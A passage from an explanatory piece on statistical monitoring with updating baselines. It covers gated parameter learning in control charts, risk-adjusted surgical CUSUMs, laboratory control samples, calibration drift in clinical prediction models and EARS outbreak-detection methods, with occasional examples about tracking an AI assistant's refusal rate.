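
| Reference points | What worked best |
|---|---|
| 50 | Shewhart: fast updating ($A = 2$) for every shift tested. CUSUM and EWMA: fast updating for shifts up to half a sigma |
| 250 | Shewhart: fast updating for a quarter-sigma shift, very slow updating for most shifts above half a sigma |
| 500 | Generally very slow updating or none |

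For shifts of 1.5 and two sigma, however, $A = 2$ and $B = 50$ gave the shortest delays for almost all charts at every reference size. With $A = 2$, the gate stays shut on average for shifts above one sigma, so fast updating carries little risk at these sizes.

With 500 or more reference points, updating often made detection worse. The estimates are already precise, so new data can improve them only slightly, while contaminated data still biases them. With this much data, Huberts, Goedhart and Does recommend an EWMA with a fixed reference for shifts up to one sigma. Their preference for the EWMA over the CUSUM is less well supported, because the main results use a CUSUM with $k = 1$, which suits shifts of two sigma.

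In the simulations, the shift is present from the first monitored point, which is the hardest case for a learning chart. The chart never receives clean data after Phase I, so every update is contaminated. If a fault began after months of normal operation, the chart would already have improved its estimates and would compare better with a fixed reference.

Huberts, Goedhart and Does also turn their results into formulas for $A$ and $B$. For a Shewhart chart with $m$ reference points that should detect a small shift of $\delta$ sigma, they recommend

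$$A = \max\left(\left\lceil 2 - \frac{\delta}{2} - \frac{m-50}{250}\right\rceil, 0\right), \qquad B = (m+50)\,\delta,$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number. They fitted these formulas to their own simulations and warn that other chart settings may need different ones.

### Bolts in truck engines

Huberts, Goedhart and Does tried both versions of the gate on data from the truck manufacturer PACCAR, where a process engineer measures the torque that wrenches apply to engine bolts. Wrenches can deteriorate with use and leave bolts too tight or too loose, so a change in torque may mean a wrench needs recalibration.

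The data set has 340 measurements, 17 from each of 20 engines. The first 102, from six engines, were the reference. The target average run length was 200, and the smallest shift of interest was 0.2 sigma. A shift is visible shortly after measurement 200, where several values are far above the earlier maximum.

With $A = 1.5$ and $B = 50$, the Shewhart chart never updated its reference and raised an alarm at measurement 255. With the values the formulas give for this case, $A = 2$ and $B = 30.4$, the chart updated several times and raised an alarm at about measurement 220. The 35 measurements between the two alarms correspond to about two engines.

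This fits the theory, since a reference of 102 points is short enough for updating to help. The first chart had no chance to benefit, because by measurement 202, the hundredth in Phase II, it could update only if its average square fell below 1.0, and the shift then made that even less likely.

A single data set cannot show how often the faster gate would admit a fault. Narrower limits also make some alarms sound earlier, whether they are true or false. The case study does not report when a wrench began to deteriorate, so the actual delays are unknown.

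### Precision against bias

Updating on contaminated data can help when the reference is short and harm when it is long. Both results are examples of a general trade-off between bias and variance. *Alternative parameter learning schemes for monitoring process stability* (Zago and Capizzi, 2023) describes fixed and fully adaptive references as the two extremes of this trade-off. A fixed reference avoids bias from new faults, while an adaptive one reduces variance.

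We can write the trade-off as a formula for the reference mean. If a reference has $n$ clean points and $c$ points with a shift of $\delta$ sigma, its mean squared error, in units of sigma squared, is

$$\underbrace{\left(\frac{c\,\delta}{n+c}\right)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n+c}}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Adding data to a baseline always reduces the sampling variance of its estimated mean, but contaminated data increase the squared bias. With 50 clean points, the mean squared error is 0.02 in units of the process variance. Adding 50 points shifted by half a standard deviation raises it to about 0.07, whereas adding 50 clean points lowers it to 0.01.

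Zago and Capizzi propose a gate that uses the chart's own statistic. Their EWMA looks only for increases, and like a CUSUM it cannot fall below zero:

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\;(1-\lambda)\,C_{t-1} + \lambda\,\frac{x_t-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}\right)$$

The chart updates the reference only when $C_t$ is zero, meaning recent data show no sign of an increase. This rule needs no $A$ or $B$, and it can react to a shift within a few points.

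Neither this rule nor Capizzi and Masarotto's discards the points it holds back. When the gate opens, all of them enter the reference, including any from a fault the chart failed to detect. The gate therefore gives the chart more time to raise an alarm. Zago and Capizzi (2022) call this period a "window of opportunity" in *Profile monitoring based on adaptive parameter learning*. If no alarm comes before the statistic returns to zero, the reference starts to include data from the fault.

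The rule was tested on simulated counts with a mean of four and a reference of 50 points. Limits were set so that 90% of charts would have an in-control average run length above 500. The fixed reference needed the widest limits and the fully adaptive one the narrowest, with the gated reference in between. For a shift of 0.35 sigma, the gated chart performed best overall. It detected the shift faster than the fixed-reference chart, even when the shift began at the first monitored point, because its limits were narrower.

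In a second test, each point was a whole curve and the reference had only 20 curves. The gated chart again did best against an immediate shift, but the fully adaptive chart did better when the shift came later. A gate is therefore the better choice for faults soon after launch, but a fault after a long quiet period does less harm to an adaptive reference.

Zago and Capizzi also ran simulations comparing their new rule with Capizzi and Masarotto's at $A = 1.5$ and $B = 50$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the new rule protected about as well against early shifts and better against late ones, because it had updated more often. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it let small shifts bias the estimates, because an EWMA with a large $\lambda$ gives little weight to older points and $C_t$ can easily drop back to zero in the middle of a small fault. Overall, both rules still did better than fixed or fully adaptive references.

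Zago and Capizzi also applied their rule to counts of COVID-19 patients in New York City's intensive care units in 2020. They used the 41 days from 18 July to 27 August, when the mean count was 66.4, as the reference and placed the start of the increase at about 25 September. The gated chart raised an alarm on 26 September, the fully adaptive chart on 27 September and the fixed-reference chart on 7 October.

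The 11-day advantage over the fixed reference is substantial. The fixed-reference chart's limit was 15% higher than the gated chart's, as expected from a guarantee based on only 41 days. The one-day difference between the two learning charts could easily be chance. All three charts treat the daily counts as independent, which is doubtful in an epidemic, so their real false-alarm rates may differ from the target.

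### When the variance changes too

The faults described so far move only the mean, but some faults also change the spread. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance* (2025) gives an example from circuit manufacturing, where a misplaced stencil changes the average thickness of the solder paste and makes it more uneven. Similarly, a faulty update to the assistant could lower the judge's mean grade and make the grades vary more from day to day.

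A gate based on squares reacts to changes in both the mean and the spread. If sigma becomes $\omega$ times its old value and the mean shifts by $\delta$ old sigmas, the average square is $\omega^2+\delta^2$. With $A = 1.5$, a 22% increase in sigma is enough to keep the gate shut on average, even if the mean stays the same. But a smaller spread can hide a shift in the mean. If sigma falls by 20%, shifts of up to 0.93 old sigmas can pass. This could happen if an update made the assistant's grades both lower and more consistent.

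If the team monitors only the mean, a moderate increase in spread can also enter the reference and widen the limits. Monitoring the variance as well can catch this, but the team then has to set two limits that together keep false alarms rare. Wendler, Beruvides and Tercero Gómez combine a CUSUM for both quantities with gated updating in *Cautious parameter learning for a joint mean and variance monitoring CUSUM scheme* (2025). In a conference talk, *Calibration of a joint monitoring scheme with cautious parameter learning*, they say that the main difficulty is choosing the two limits, because each has to allow for estimation error.

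Wendler and colleagues' simulations favour a conservative updating rule even when the initial reference is small, whereas Huberts, Goedhart and Does recommend fast updating for a Shewhart chart with 50 points. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two groups use different criteria. Huberts, Goedhart and Does look for the shortest delay in detecting a shift that is present from the start. Wendler and colleagues vary the time at which the change begins and weigh the detection delay against the probability of a false alarm before the change. They also monitor the variance, where contamination causes separate problems.

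## What have surgery, laboratories and clinical prediction models shown?

For decades, hospitals have charted surgical deaths, laboratory measurements and the accuracy of risk predictions, and what is normal for each keeps changing. Surgical patients are getting older on average, surgery is getting safer, and laboratories change suppliers.

### A separate reference for each patient

A good surgeon who takes the sickest patients may lose more patients than a poor surgeon who takes easy cases. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, therefore replaced the single reference rate with a predicted risk for each patient. Their data cover 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998, and 6.6% of the patients died within 30 days of surgery. The first two years, which included 2,218 operations and 143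 deaths, were Phase I.

They predicted the risk of death $p$ from the Parsonnet score, which combines age, diabetes, kidney function and other facts known before the operation:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -3.68 + 0.077 \times \text{score}$$

The paper prints the slope as 0.77, but only 0.077 reproduces the risks it reports. A patient with a score of zero has a 2.5% risk of dying, and the patient with the highest score, 71, has an 86% risk.

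The chart is a CUSUM that looks for a doubling of the odds of death. Doubling the odds changes a patient's risk from $p$ to $2p/(1+p)$. After each operation, the chart adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the outcome was with doubled odds and with the reference odds:

$$W = \begin{cases} \log\dfrac{2}{1+p} & \text{if the patient dies} \\[2mm] -\log(1+p) & \text{if the patient survives} \end{cases}$$

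For a patient with a score of zero, the lowest risk, a death adds 0.67 to the running sum and survival subtracts 0.024. For a patient with a score of 50, whose risk is 54%, a death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. The chart raises an alarm when the sum reaches 4.5. Seven deaths in a row would reach that limit if the patients all had a score of zero, compared with 18 if they all had a score of 50.

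With this limit, the centre would get a false alarm every 9,600 operations, or about once every nine years. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would take 215 operations on average to detect it. A CUSUM that added up observed minus expected deaths would take 485.

Only 2.5% of the trainee surgeons' patients at the centre died. An ordinary CUSUM, with the same reference rate for every surgeon, signalled around March 1995 that the trainees were outperforming their colleagues. The risk-adjusted chart did not signal, because the trainees had easier cases. Before the end of 1994, the ordinary chart also signalled too many deaths for one experienced surgeon with high-risk patients, but the risk-adjusted chart did not.

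The adjustment accounts only for factors included in the score. If a trainee's operation ran into serious difficulty, a consultant took over and the case was counted as the consultant's. No preoperative score can correct for this. Steiner and colleagues also warn that adding factors that depend on a surgeon's judgement, such as how difficult the coronary arteries are, would let surgeons inflate their patients' predicted risks.

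Under the same limit, false-alarm rates can differ between surgeons even when the risk model is correct, because the average run length depends heavily on the mix of patients. *The Monitoring and Improvement of Surgical-Outcome Quality* (Woodall, Fogel and Steiner, 2015) describes a solution that recalculates the limit by simulation after each patient. The limit then adapts to the actual sequence of patients' risks, while the risk model stays fixed.

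### How many deaths a reference needs

Deaths are rare, so a surgical reference needs many operations. *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance* (Jones and Steiner, 2012) drew 1,000 artificial references of each size from the British data and set the limits for an ARL of 1,000 patients. The true ARL ranged from 564 to 1,420, with a standard deviation of 132, when the reference had 760 patients and about 50 deaths. The standard deviation fell to 57 with 3,800 patients and about 250 deaths.

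These ranges are probably too narrow. Jones and Steiner let the estimated risks affect only the control limit, and calculated the run lengths with the true risks. A hospital also uses the estimated risks to calculate each patient's weight. A death rate estimated from 50 deaths is typically off by 14%. In an approximate calculation where all patients have the same risk, a reference rate 14% too high doubles the average run length, and one 14% too low halves it.

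Most of the error in their simulations came from estimating the overall death rate. With about 100 deaths in the reference, the standard deviation of the ARL was 89 with risk adjustment and still 80 when every patient had the same risk. They suggest widening the limit, in this case from 2.71 to 2.84, to keep the ARL above 1,000 for 95% of references. If data are scarce, they also suggest starting to monitor early and continuing to update the risk model, but only with in-control data.

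A surgeon who performs 200 operations a year and loses 3% of the patients will have 50 deaths on record only after about eight years. Hospitals therefore usually use a risk model fitted elsewhere to data from many centres. Woodall and colleagues point out that a chart based on such a model compares the surgeon with an external standard, and that the model's builders often choose the baseline period somewhat arbitrarily. A surgeon can therefore be "out of control" on the first day of monitoring without any change in performance.

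### When surgery gets safer and the risk model stays the same

The logistic EuroSCORE was the dominant risk model for heart surgery in Europe for about ten years. *Dynamic Trends in Cardiac Surgery* compares its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011. Over that period, hospital deaths fell from 4.1% to 2.8% of operations. The mean predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, because patients were getting older and having more complex operations. By the end, the model predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred.

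Suppose a hospital with average results used this model in a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death. If every patient has a predicted risk of 7.6%, the sum rises on average only when more than 10.6% of patients die. The hospital's death rate could almost quadruple before it reached that level. The table gives approximate average run lengths, in operations, for a limit of 4.5.

| True death rate | Outdated reference (7.6%) | Correct reference (2.8%) |
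|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | almost never an alarm | 16,000 |
| 5.4% (odds doubled) | 160,000 | 380 |
| 10.6% | 520 | 100 |

With the outdated reference, the hospital would get no false alarms but would miss a doubling of the odds of death. Real patients differ in risk, so the exact figures would change, but the problem would remain.

Many hospitals also plot a *variable life-adjusted display* (VLAD), a running total of predicted minus observed deaths, labelled "lives saved". For the same hospital, the VLAD would show 48 "lives saved" per 1,000 operations only because the outdated model predicts too many deaths. If the odds of death then doubled, the total would still rise by about 22 per 1,000 operations.

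Steiner and colleagues anticipated this problem. They run a second CUSUM to detect a halving of the odds of death, and recommend re-estimating the death rate when it signals an improvement. With the limit they use, this chart would detect the EuroSCORE's error after about 200 operations, a warning that a hospital monitoring only for excess deaths would not get.

A chart that signals changes in both directions can have the opposite problem, a permanent alarm. *Development and validation of the predictive risk of death model* applied an older risk model, APACHE III-j, to patients in 44 Japanese intensive care units. The model overestimated the risk of death, and an EWMA chart based on it was out of control throughout the study. After recalibration, the charts looked reasonable. A hospital can at least infer from a permanent alarm that the reference is wrong, but it can't use the alarm to detect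 a new change.

### What recalibration fixes and what it can hide

In *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) compared four ways of treating the reference, using data on over 300,000 heart operations: leaving the model unchanged, refitting it at regular intervals, refitting it to a rolling window, and updating it continuously. According to their slides for a conference talk, *Dynamic clinical prediction models for cardiac surgery*, the rolling window covers two years and the continuous method takes in new data every month. The continuous method assumes that each coefficient changes slightly between updates, so older data gradually lose influence.

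The model's intercept, which sets the overall level of risk, fell steadily over the ten years. Some risk factors, such as the urgency of the operation, had roughly the same effect throughout. Others, including poor function of the left ventricle and surgery on the thoracic aorta, added less risk than they did in the unchanged model. Changing only the intercept would therefore have corrected the average prediction but left some patients' predictions wrong. Hickey and colleagues conclude that hospitals need to refit the model regularly or use one that updates continuously.

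That conclusion is well supported for predicting a patient's risk, but it doesn't show that an updated model is better at detecting worse surgery, because updating would also adjust the model to a rise in deaths. In these data, the death rate fell by about 0.14 percentage points a year. Data in a two-year window are on average one year old, so a refitted model would overpredict by only about that much. If the death rate rose as fast, a centre with 1,000 operations a year would see between one and two more deaths a year than the model predicted, while chance alone typically changes the annual number by about five.

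*Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* describes an early chart for heart surgery. The chart compares the most recent patients, enough of them for 16 expected deaths, with all earlier ones. This expanding baseline helps if the first estimate of risk was poor. But Steiner and colleagues warn that the chart may miss small, gradual changes, and that the updating makes its run lengths hard to calculate.

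Pooling data from many hospitals gives some protection against this. The national data came from 37 hospitals. If the death rate doubled at one hospital of average size, the national rate would rise by a thirty-seventh, from 2.8% to about 2.9%. A refitted national model would barely change, and the failing hospital would still stand out. If care declined everywhere, for example because of a shared faulty device, the refitted model would predict the higher death rate, which would mask the decline.

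The US Veterans Affairs system pools its data in this way. It began to report risk-adjusted deaths in intensive care in 2005. *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* reports that it has since extended its model to all inpatients and recalibrates it every year. Surgeons in Europe have updated their model, EuroSCORE, less often. EuroSCORE II replaced the logistic EuroSCORE in 2012, and it soon overpredicted deaths too. In *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023) found that the ratio of observed to predicted deaths in Dutch data from 2013 to 2019 was between 0.50 and 0.95. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* reports that researchers have recently developed EuroSCORE 3 to recalibrate the predictions again.

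### Control samples in laboratories

Clinical laboratories, unlike surgical departments, can test a sample that should give the same result every day. Technicians measure this *control material* alongside patients' samples and plot its results on a Levey–Jennings chart, a Shewhart chart with a fixed mean and sigma. They usually treat a control result more than two sigma from the mean as a warning, and one more than three sigma away as a reason to hold back patients' results until they have found the cause.

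When a batch of control material runs out, the laboratory has to reset its reference for the next one. A common rule asks for at least 20 measurements on separate days. With 20 measurements, the estimated mean is typically off by 0.22 standard deviations, and the estimated standard deviation is typically off by 16%. Many laboratories therefore estimate only the mean from the new batch and take the relative spread from earlier batches, which they have measured hundreds of times. If the standard deviation for earlier batches was 2% of their mean and the new batch averages 150 units, the laboratory sets the new standard deviation at 3 units.

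A new lot of reagent, the chemical that reacts with the sample, can shift the control results while patients' results stay the same. This happens because manufacturers process control material in ways that stop it reacting exactly like fresh blood. The laboratory can check by measuring the same patients' samples with both lots. If the results agree, the laboratory can safely reset the control mean. If they differ, the new reagent may be at fault, and resetting the mean would hide the error.

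Some laboratories instead calculate the limits from all the control results of the past few months. Suppose these cover two reagent lots in equal parts, and the control results were two sigma higher with the second lot. The combined data have a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 2^2\right) = 2\sigma^2,$$

so the estimated sigma is 41% too high. The centre of the chart also lies one sigma below the current mean. If the instrument now develops a fault that raises results by two sigma, the chart takes about nine measurements on average to detect it. If the fault lowers results by two sigma, the chart takes about 1,700. With a correct reference, it would take six in either direction.

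Instrument faults left in the data widen the limits in the same way, but deleting every unusual result makes the limits too narrow. Suppose a laboratory recalculates sigma each month from the latest results and leaves out those beyond two sigma. The first month's estimate is 12% too low. This narrows the next month's limits, so the laboratory deletes more good results and the estimate shrinks again. After many months, it settles at about 27% below the true sigma. One good result in seven then falls outside the two-sigma limits, and one in 34 falls outside the three-sigma limits. A laboratory can avoid this by deleting only results with a documented fault.

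### Averages of patients' results

Laboratories can also monitor an instrument by plotting the average of the most recent patient results against a fixed target. Because the target does not move, a lasting error stays visible, as it does on an EWMA chart.

Patients' results vary much more than repeated measurements of one control sample, so the laboratory has to average many of them. If patients' results have four times the standard deviation of control results, the average of 50 patients has a standard deviation of $4/\sqrt{50} = 0.57$ control sigma, and its three-sigma limits lie 1.7 control sigma from the target. An error of two control sigma will usually push the average over the limit within about 50 patients, which a busy laboratory may test in an hour. If the laboratory instead measured a control sample once a day, it would take six days on average to detect the same error.

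However, the average also moves when the patients change. If a Tuesday kidney clinic shifts the average result by half a patient standard deviation, the chart shows the same two-sigma change as an instrument error of that size would. Laboratories reduce this problem by excluding extreme results or particular wards. But excluding extreme results can also make instrument errors harder to detect, because an error pushes some results past the cut-off, and those results would have moved the average most.

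Control samples and patient averages complement each other. If only the patient average shifts, the patients have probably changed. If both shift, the instrument is the more likely cause. A team that monitors an AI assistant can make the same comparison between fixed prompts and live traffic.

### Hospital models that still rank patients correctly

Hospitals also use models to predict which patients will develop a complication, so that staff can act early. Such a model's *discrimination* and *calibration* can change separately. Discrimination is its ability to rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by the c-statistic, the probability that a patient who develops the complication received a higher predicted risk than one who doesn't. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates.

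*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a study in which Davis and colleagues used data from 2003 to build models that predict kidney injury in hospital. They used logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and other methods, and tested the models on patients admitted up to 2012. Every model increasingly overestimated the risk, while the c-statistic stayed at about 0.75. The share of patients with kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, and patients were older and took more medications.

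The EuroSCORE followed the same pattern, in that its c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout the decade in which its predictions became so inaccurate. If every patient's odds fall by half, the model still ranks patients in the same order, so the c-statistic hardly changes. A hospital that charts only discrimination will miss this kind of drift, whether its reference is fixed or adaptive.

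Changes in measurement can also worsen calibration, even when patients and care stay the same. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites nine real examples in which a new way of measuring a predictor made a model's predicted risks wrong. In such cases, the best remedy may be to correct the measurement, because refitting the model would build the new measurement error into it.

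### When to update, and on which data

Frequent updating does best in comparisons of predictive accuracy. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* tested several methods with different update intervals and window lengths. Frequent recalibration, which corrects a model's predictions without rebuilding it, outperformed the other strategies, and its performance depended least on the interval and window length chosen.

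The window still has to contain enough patients. For a model of survival among hospitalised COVID-19 patients, *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used the most recent 2,000. A shorter window would have followed the pandemic more closely but contained too few patients for some ways of refitting the model. If 10% of the 2,000 patients die, the estimated death rate has a typical relative error of about 7%.

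In 2020 Davis and colleagues proposed updating a model only when its calibration has deteriorated. Their detector works in three steps:

1. After each new patient, it slightly adjusts a calibration curve, which relates predicted risks to observed rates.
2. It uses this curve to estimate the size of the model's current error and adds the estimate to a window of recent errors.
3. It compares the older and newer parts of the window at many possible dividing points. If the newer errors are clearly larger, it raises an alarm and discards the older part.

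The hospital could use the data in the remaining window to update the model. In the simulations, these windows consisted mainly of data from after the change.

A window of this kind handles slow drift better than one of fixed length, because it keeps growing until it finds a difference. For the assistant from the earlier sections, whose refusal rate rises by 0.0145 sigma a day, a detector that requires a difference of four standard errors between the two halves of the window will find the drift after about 107 days. A 30-day rolling baseline never shows a gap of more than 0.22 sigma. The growing window also discards its old data eventually, but the team gets an alarm each time.

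A detected change isn't enough to decide whether the hospital should update its model. Data from after the change are the right ones to use if treatment has improved, but they are contaminated if the change came from a faulty measurement or worse care. A hospital can partly avoid this conflict by using an updated model for treatment decisions and keeping a copy of the old one for monitoring.

### Warnings that change the outcome

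A prediction can also change the outcome that the hospital later uses to judge it. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, call this problem confounding medical interventions. If a model predicts a high risk of a complication, doctors are more likely to give preventive treatment, which may stop a complication that would otherwise have occurred.

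Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk of a complication for each of 1,000 patients, and doctors treat all of them with a drug that halves the risk. About 150 patients have the complication instead of 300, so the model appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates the model on these outcomes, it will give similar patients a 15% risk. Doctors may then stop giving the drug, and the rate would return to 30%. The outcomes were recorded accurately, but they reflect the effect of the drug, and doctors need to know the risk without it.

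Monitoring only untreated patients removes the drug's direct effect but creates other problems. Most untreated patients have low predicted risks, so they don't represent everyone the model makes predictions for. The share of patients treated also changes as doctors gain or lose trust in the model, which makes successive observations depend on each other. Feng and colleagues warn that a monitor that doesn't account for these effects may raise too many false alarms. They developed a CUSUM whose control limits change during monitoring, and used it on data from the COVID-19 pandemic to look for worsening calibration in a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery.

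Their simulations also examine how trusting a model too much can delay the discovery that it has got worse. Suppose the model predicts a 30% risk for 200 patients a month, but their true risk without treatment has risen to 45%. If doctors treat half of them, the expected difference between the observed and predicted rates among the 100 untreated patients is about 3.3 standard errors after one month. If doctors treat 90%, only 20 patients remain untreated and the expected difference is 1.5 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance.

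Even a large untreated group can give misleading results if doctors know things about their patients that the hospital's records don't contain. If doctors give the drug to patients who look especially ill, the untreated patients will be the healthier ones. The model will then seem to overestimate the risk even if its predictions are correct, and recalibrating it on the untreated patients would make its predictions too low.

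## How does disease surveillance keep an outbreak out of its own baseline?

Health agencies count cases or clinic visits every day or week and look for unexpected rises. They can rarely use a fixed reference, because normal counts change too much. In data from US military clinics, each weekday accounts for 16% to 21% of the week's visits and each weekend day for only 3% to 4%. Counts also shift when reporting changes. During a German *E. coli* outbreak in 2011, reported *Campylobacter* infections rose, probably because doctors were testing more patients.

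The seasons cause the largest swings in daily counts. In *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008) simulate counts that average 90 but rise and fall by up to 80 over the year, with a random daily standard deviation of 10 in one scenario. Normal counts at the winter peak are then eight standard deviations above the yearly mean, so a chart fixed at that mean would raise an alarm every day around the peak. A baseline computed from recent days adjusts to the season, but an outbreak also raises it.

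### Three methods with a seven-day baseline

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) for places with little or no past data, such as a city hosting the Olympic Games. Its methods C1 and C2 both calculate

$$C(t) = \frac{y_t - \bar y}{s},$$

where $y_t$ is today's count, and $\bar y$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of seven earlier days. C1 uses the seven days just before today. C2 skips the two most recent days and uses the seven before them, so that the first days of an outbreak stay out of the baseline. Both raise an alarm above 3. They are Shewhart charts with a rolling baseline, although some papers call them CUSUMs.

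C3 adds up the C2 values of the last three days, after subtracting 1 from each and replacing negative results with zero:

$$C3(t) = \sum_{i=0}^{2}\max\left(0,\;C2(t-i)-1\right)$$

It raises an alarm above 2.

Seven days are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, so *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017) gives a corrected limit based on Student's $t$ distribution. By that formula, a normally distributed count exceeds the usual three-sigma limit on 1.5% of days, or once in 65 days, rather than the expected 0.135%. Lowering the rate to 0.135% would require a limit about 5.2 estimated standard deviations above the mean.

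*Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) applies C1 to weekly German reports of *Salmonella* Newport. C1 raised four alarms during a 2011 outbreak caused by contaminated sprouts. Those weeks then entered the baseline and pushed the limit so high that C1 would have missed a smaller outbreak straight afterwards.

### A slow rise worked by hand

Suppose a hospital normally sees 20 fever patients a day, with a standard deviation of 4.5. In the nine days before an outbreak, it sees 20, 17, 25, 14, 22, 19, 26, 13 and 24. The count is 22 on the first day of the outbreak and rises by two each day after that.

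On the seventh day of the outbreak, the count is 34. The C1 baseline contains 24, 22, 24, 26, 28, 30 and 32, with a mean of 26.6 and a standard deviation of 3.6, so C1 is (34 − 26.6)/3.6 = 2.1. The C2 baseline contains 26, 13, 24, 22, 24, 26 and 28, with a mean of 23.3 and a standard deviation of 4.9, so C2 is (34 − 23.3)/4.9 = 2.2. A fixed reference with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4.5 gives (34 − 20)/4.5 = 3.1.

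| Day of outbreak | Count | C1 | C2 | C3 | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 30 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 32 | 1.5 | 2.1 | **2.8** | 2.7 |
| 7 | 34 | 2.1 | 2.2 | **3.3** | **3.1** |
| 8 | 36 | 1.9 | 2.2 | **3.5** | **3.6** |
| 9 | 38 | 1.9 | **3.2** | **4.6** | **4.0** |
| 10 | 40 | 1.9 | 2.8 | **5.2** | **4.4** |

C1 never raises an alarm. C2 raises one on the ninth day, but only because the unusually low count of 13 has just left its baseline, which lowers the standard deviation from 5.5 to 3.6. C3 raises an alarm a day earlier than the fixed reference but also raises more false alarms.

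If the rise continues at the same pace, C1 stays at 1.9 and C2 at 2.8, however many patients arrive. The speed of the rise cancels out, as it does for any rolling baseline that re-estimates sigma from a steady drift. With a gap of $g$ days, the limiting value for a seven-day baseline is

$$\frac{4+g}{\sqrt{7\times 8/12}} = \frac{4+g}{2.16}.$$

A two-day gap leaves this just below 3, while a three-day gap would raise it to 3.2. Random variation in the counts lowers these values further.

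### What the gap adds

Now suppose sigma is known and the mean rises by $b$ a day. Without a gap, a rolling baseline of $w$ days lags by $b(w+1)/2$, as before. Leaving out the latest $g$ days makes the baseline $g$ days older, so the difference between today's expected count and the baseline mean becomes

$$\frac{b(w+1)}{2} + bg.$$

When an outbreak grows quickly, by one sigma a day, C2's two-day gap between the baseline and the current day raises the difference between the current count and the baseline mean from four sigma to six. The refusal rate of the AI assistant in the earlier sections drifts by 0.0145 sigma a day, so a two-day gap after a 30-day baseline adds only 0.03 sigma to a difference of 0.22. The gap would have to last about 192 days for the difference to reach three sigma.

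After a sudden jump, the difference stays at its full size for $g+1$ days instead of one, and disappears after $w+g$ days instead of $w$. With the gap, the baseline also adapts more slowly to harmless changes. A 30-day baseline with a 192-day gap would take more than seven months to adapt to a justified rise in refusals, and until then it would raise many of the same false alarms as a fixed reference.

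A gap also makes the baseline lag further behind seasonal changes. In the simulation with a seasonal swing of 80, normal counts rise by up to 1.4 a day in autumn. At that rate, C1's baseline is 5.5 cases below the normal level and C2's is 8.3 below. With a gap of half a year, the chart would compare winter with summer, so a long gap works only if the agency also models the season.

### How well the EARS methods work

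The clearest evidence for the two-day gap comes from *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005), which tested the methods on 56,000 simulated six-year series. The simulated outbreaks began quickly, began slowly or lasted a single day. C1, which has no gap, detected 60% of the outbreaks, and C2, which has one, detected 71%. Both raised false alarms on 2.8% of days in series without outbreaks, so the gap improved detection without increasing false alarms. C3 detected 82%, but its false-alarm rate in those series was 4.8%.

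Hutwagner and colleagues conclude that methods without long historical data perform about as well as two that use five years of it. Fricker and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion when they compared EARS with a stronger alternative. This method fits a straight line and day-of-the-week effects to the last 56 days, predicts today's count, and feeds the prediction errors into a CUSUM. They set every method's limit so that false alarms were 100 days apart on average, then added outbreaks lasting three to 15 days.

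In the scenario with a large seasonal swing and little daily noise, C1 and C2 caught between 25% and 35% of medium-sized outbreaks, while the CUSUM caught nearly 80% of those that lasted 15 days. C1 and C2 sometimes detected outbreaks a day or two sooner on average than the CUSUM, but that average excludes the outbreaks they missed.

Among the largest outbreaks, C1 missed more of the long ones than of the shorter ones because the long ones contaminated its baseline. C2 had this problem much less.

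The CUSUM did better partly because of its longer baseline and partly because it adds up evidence over time. When its regression used only seven days of data instead of 56, it did about as well as the EARS methods. A Shewhart chart on the errors of the same 56-day regression missed far more outbreaks than the CUSUM did.

However, these results do not extend to slow drift. A straight line fitted to 56 days predicts a steady drift correctly, so once the drift fills the baseline, the expected prediction error is zero. A plain 56-day average would still show an error equal to 28.5 days of drift. Fricker and colleagues' longest outbreak filled only about a quarter of the baseline, so the line could not fully adapt to it.

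In the same simulations, the limit needed to get 100 days between false alarms ranged from 2.7 to 8.2 for C1 and from 3.0 to 18.2 for C3, depending on the scenario. If an agency uses the standard limits for every disease, its false-alarm rates will therefore differ widely between diseases.

### Simple repairs to C2

In *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009) tested four changes to C2 on real daily counts from 308 military facilities and 340 hospital emergency departments. They added artificial cases to single days and set each method's limit so that it raised an alarm on 1% of the original days. The table shows the share of these artificial increases that C2 detected as the team made the changes one after another.

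| Change to C2 | Military facilities | Emergency departments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 40.2% |
| Adjust for the facility's total visits | 43.9% | 39.1% |
| Never use a standard deviation below 1 | 70.8% | 53.6% |
| Lengthen the baseline to 28 days | 79.4% | 64.8% |
| Separate baselines for weekdays and weekends | 82.0% | 62.1% |

Separate baselines helped the military facilities, where visits drop sharply at weekends. They slightly hurt the emergency departments, which have almost no weekly pattern, because each baseline had to use older data.

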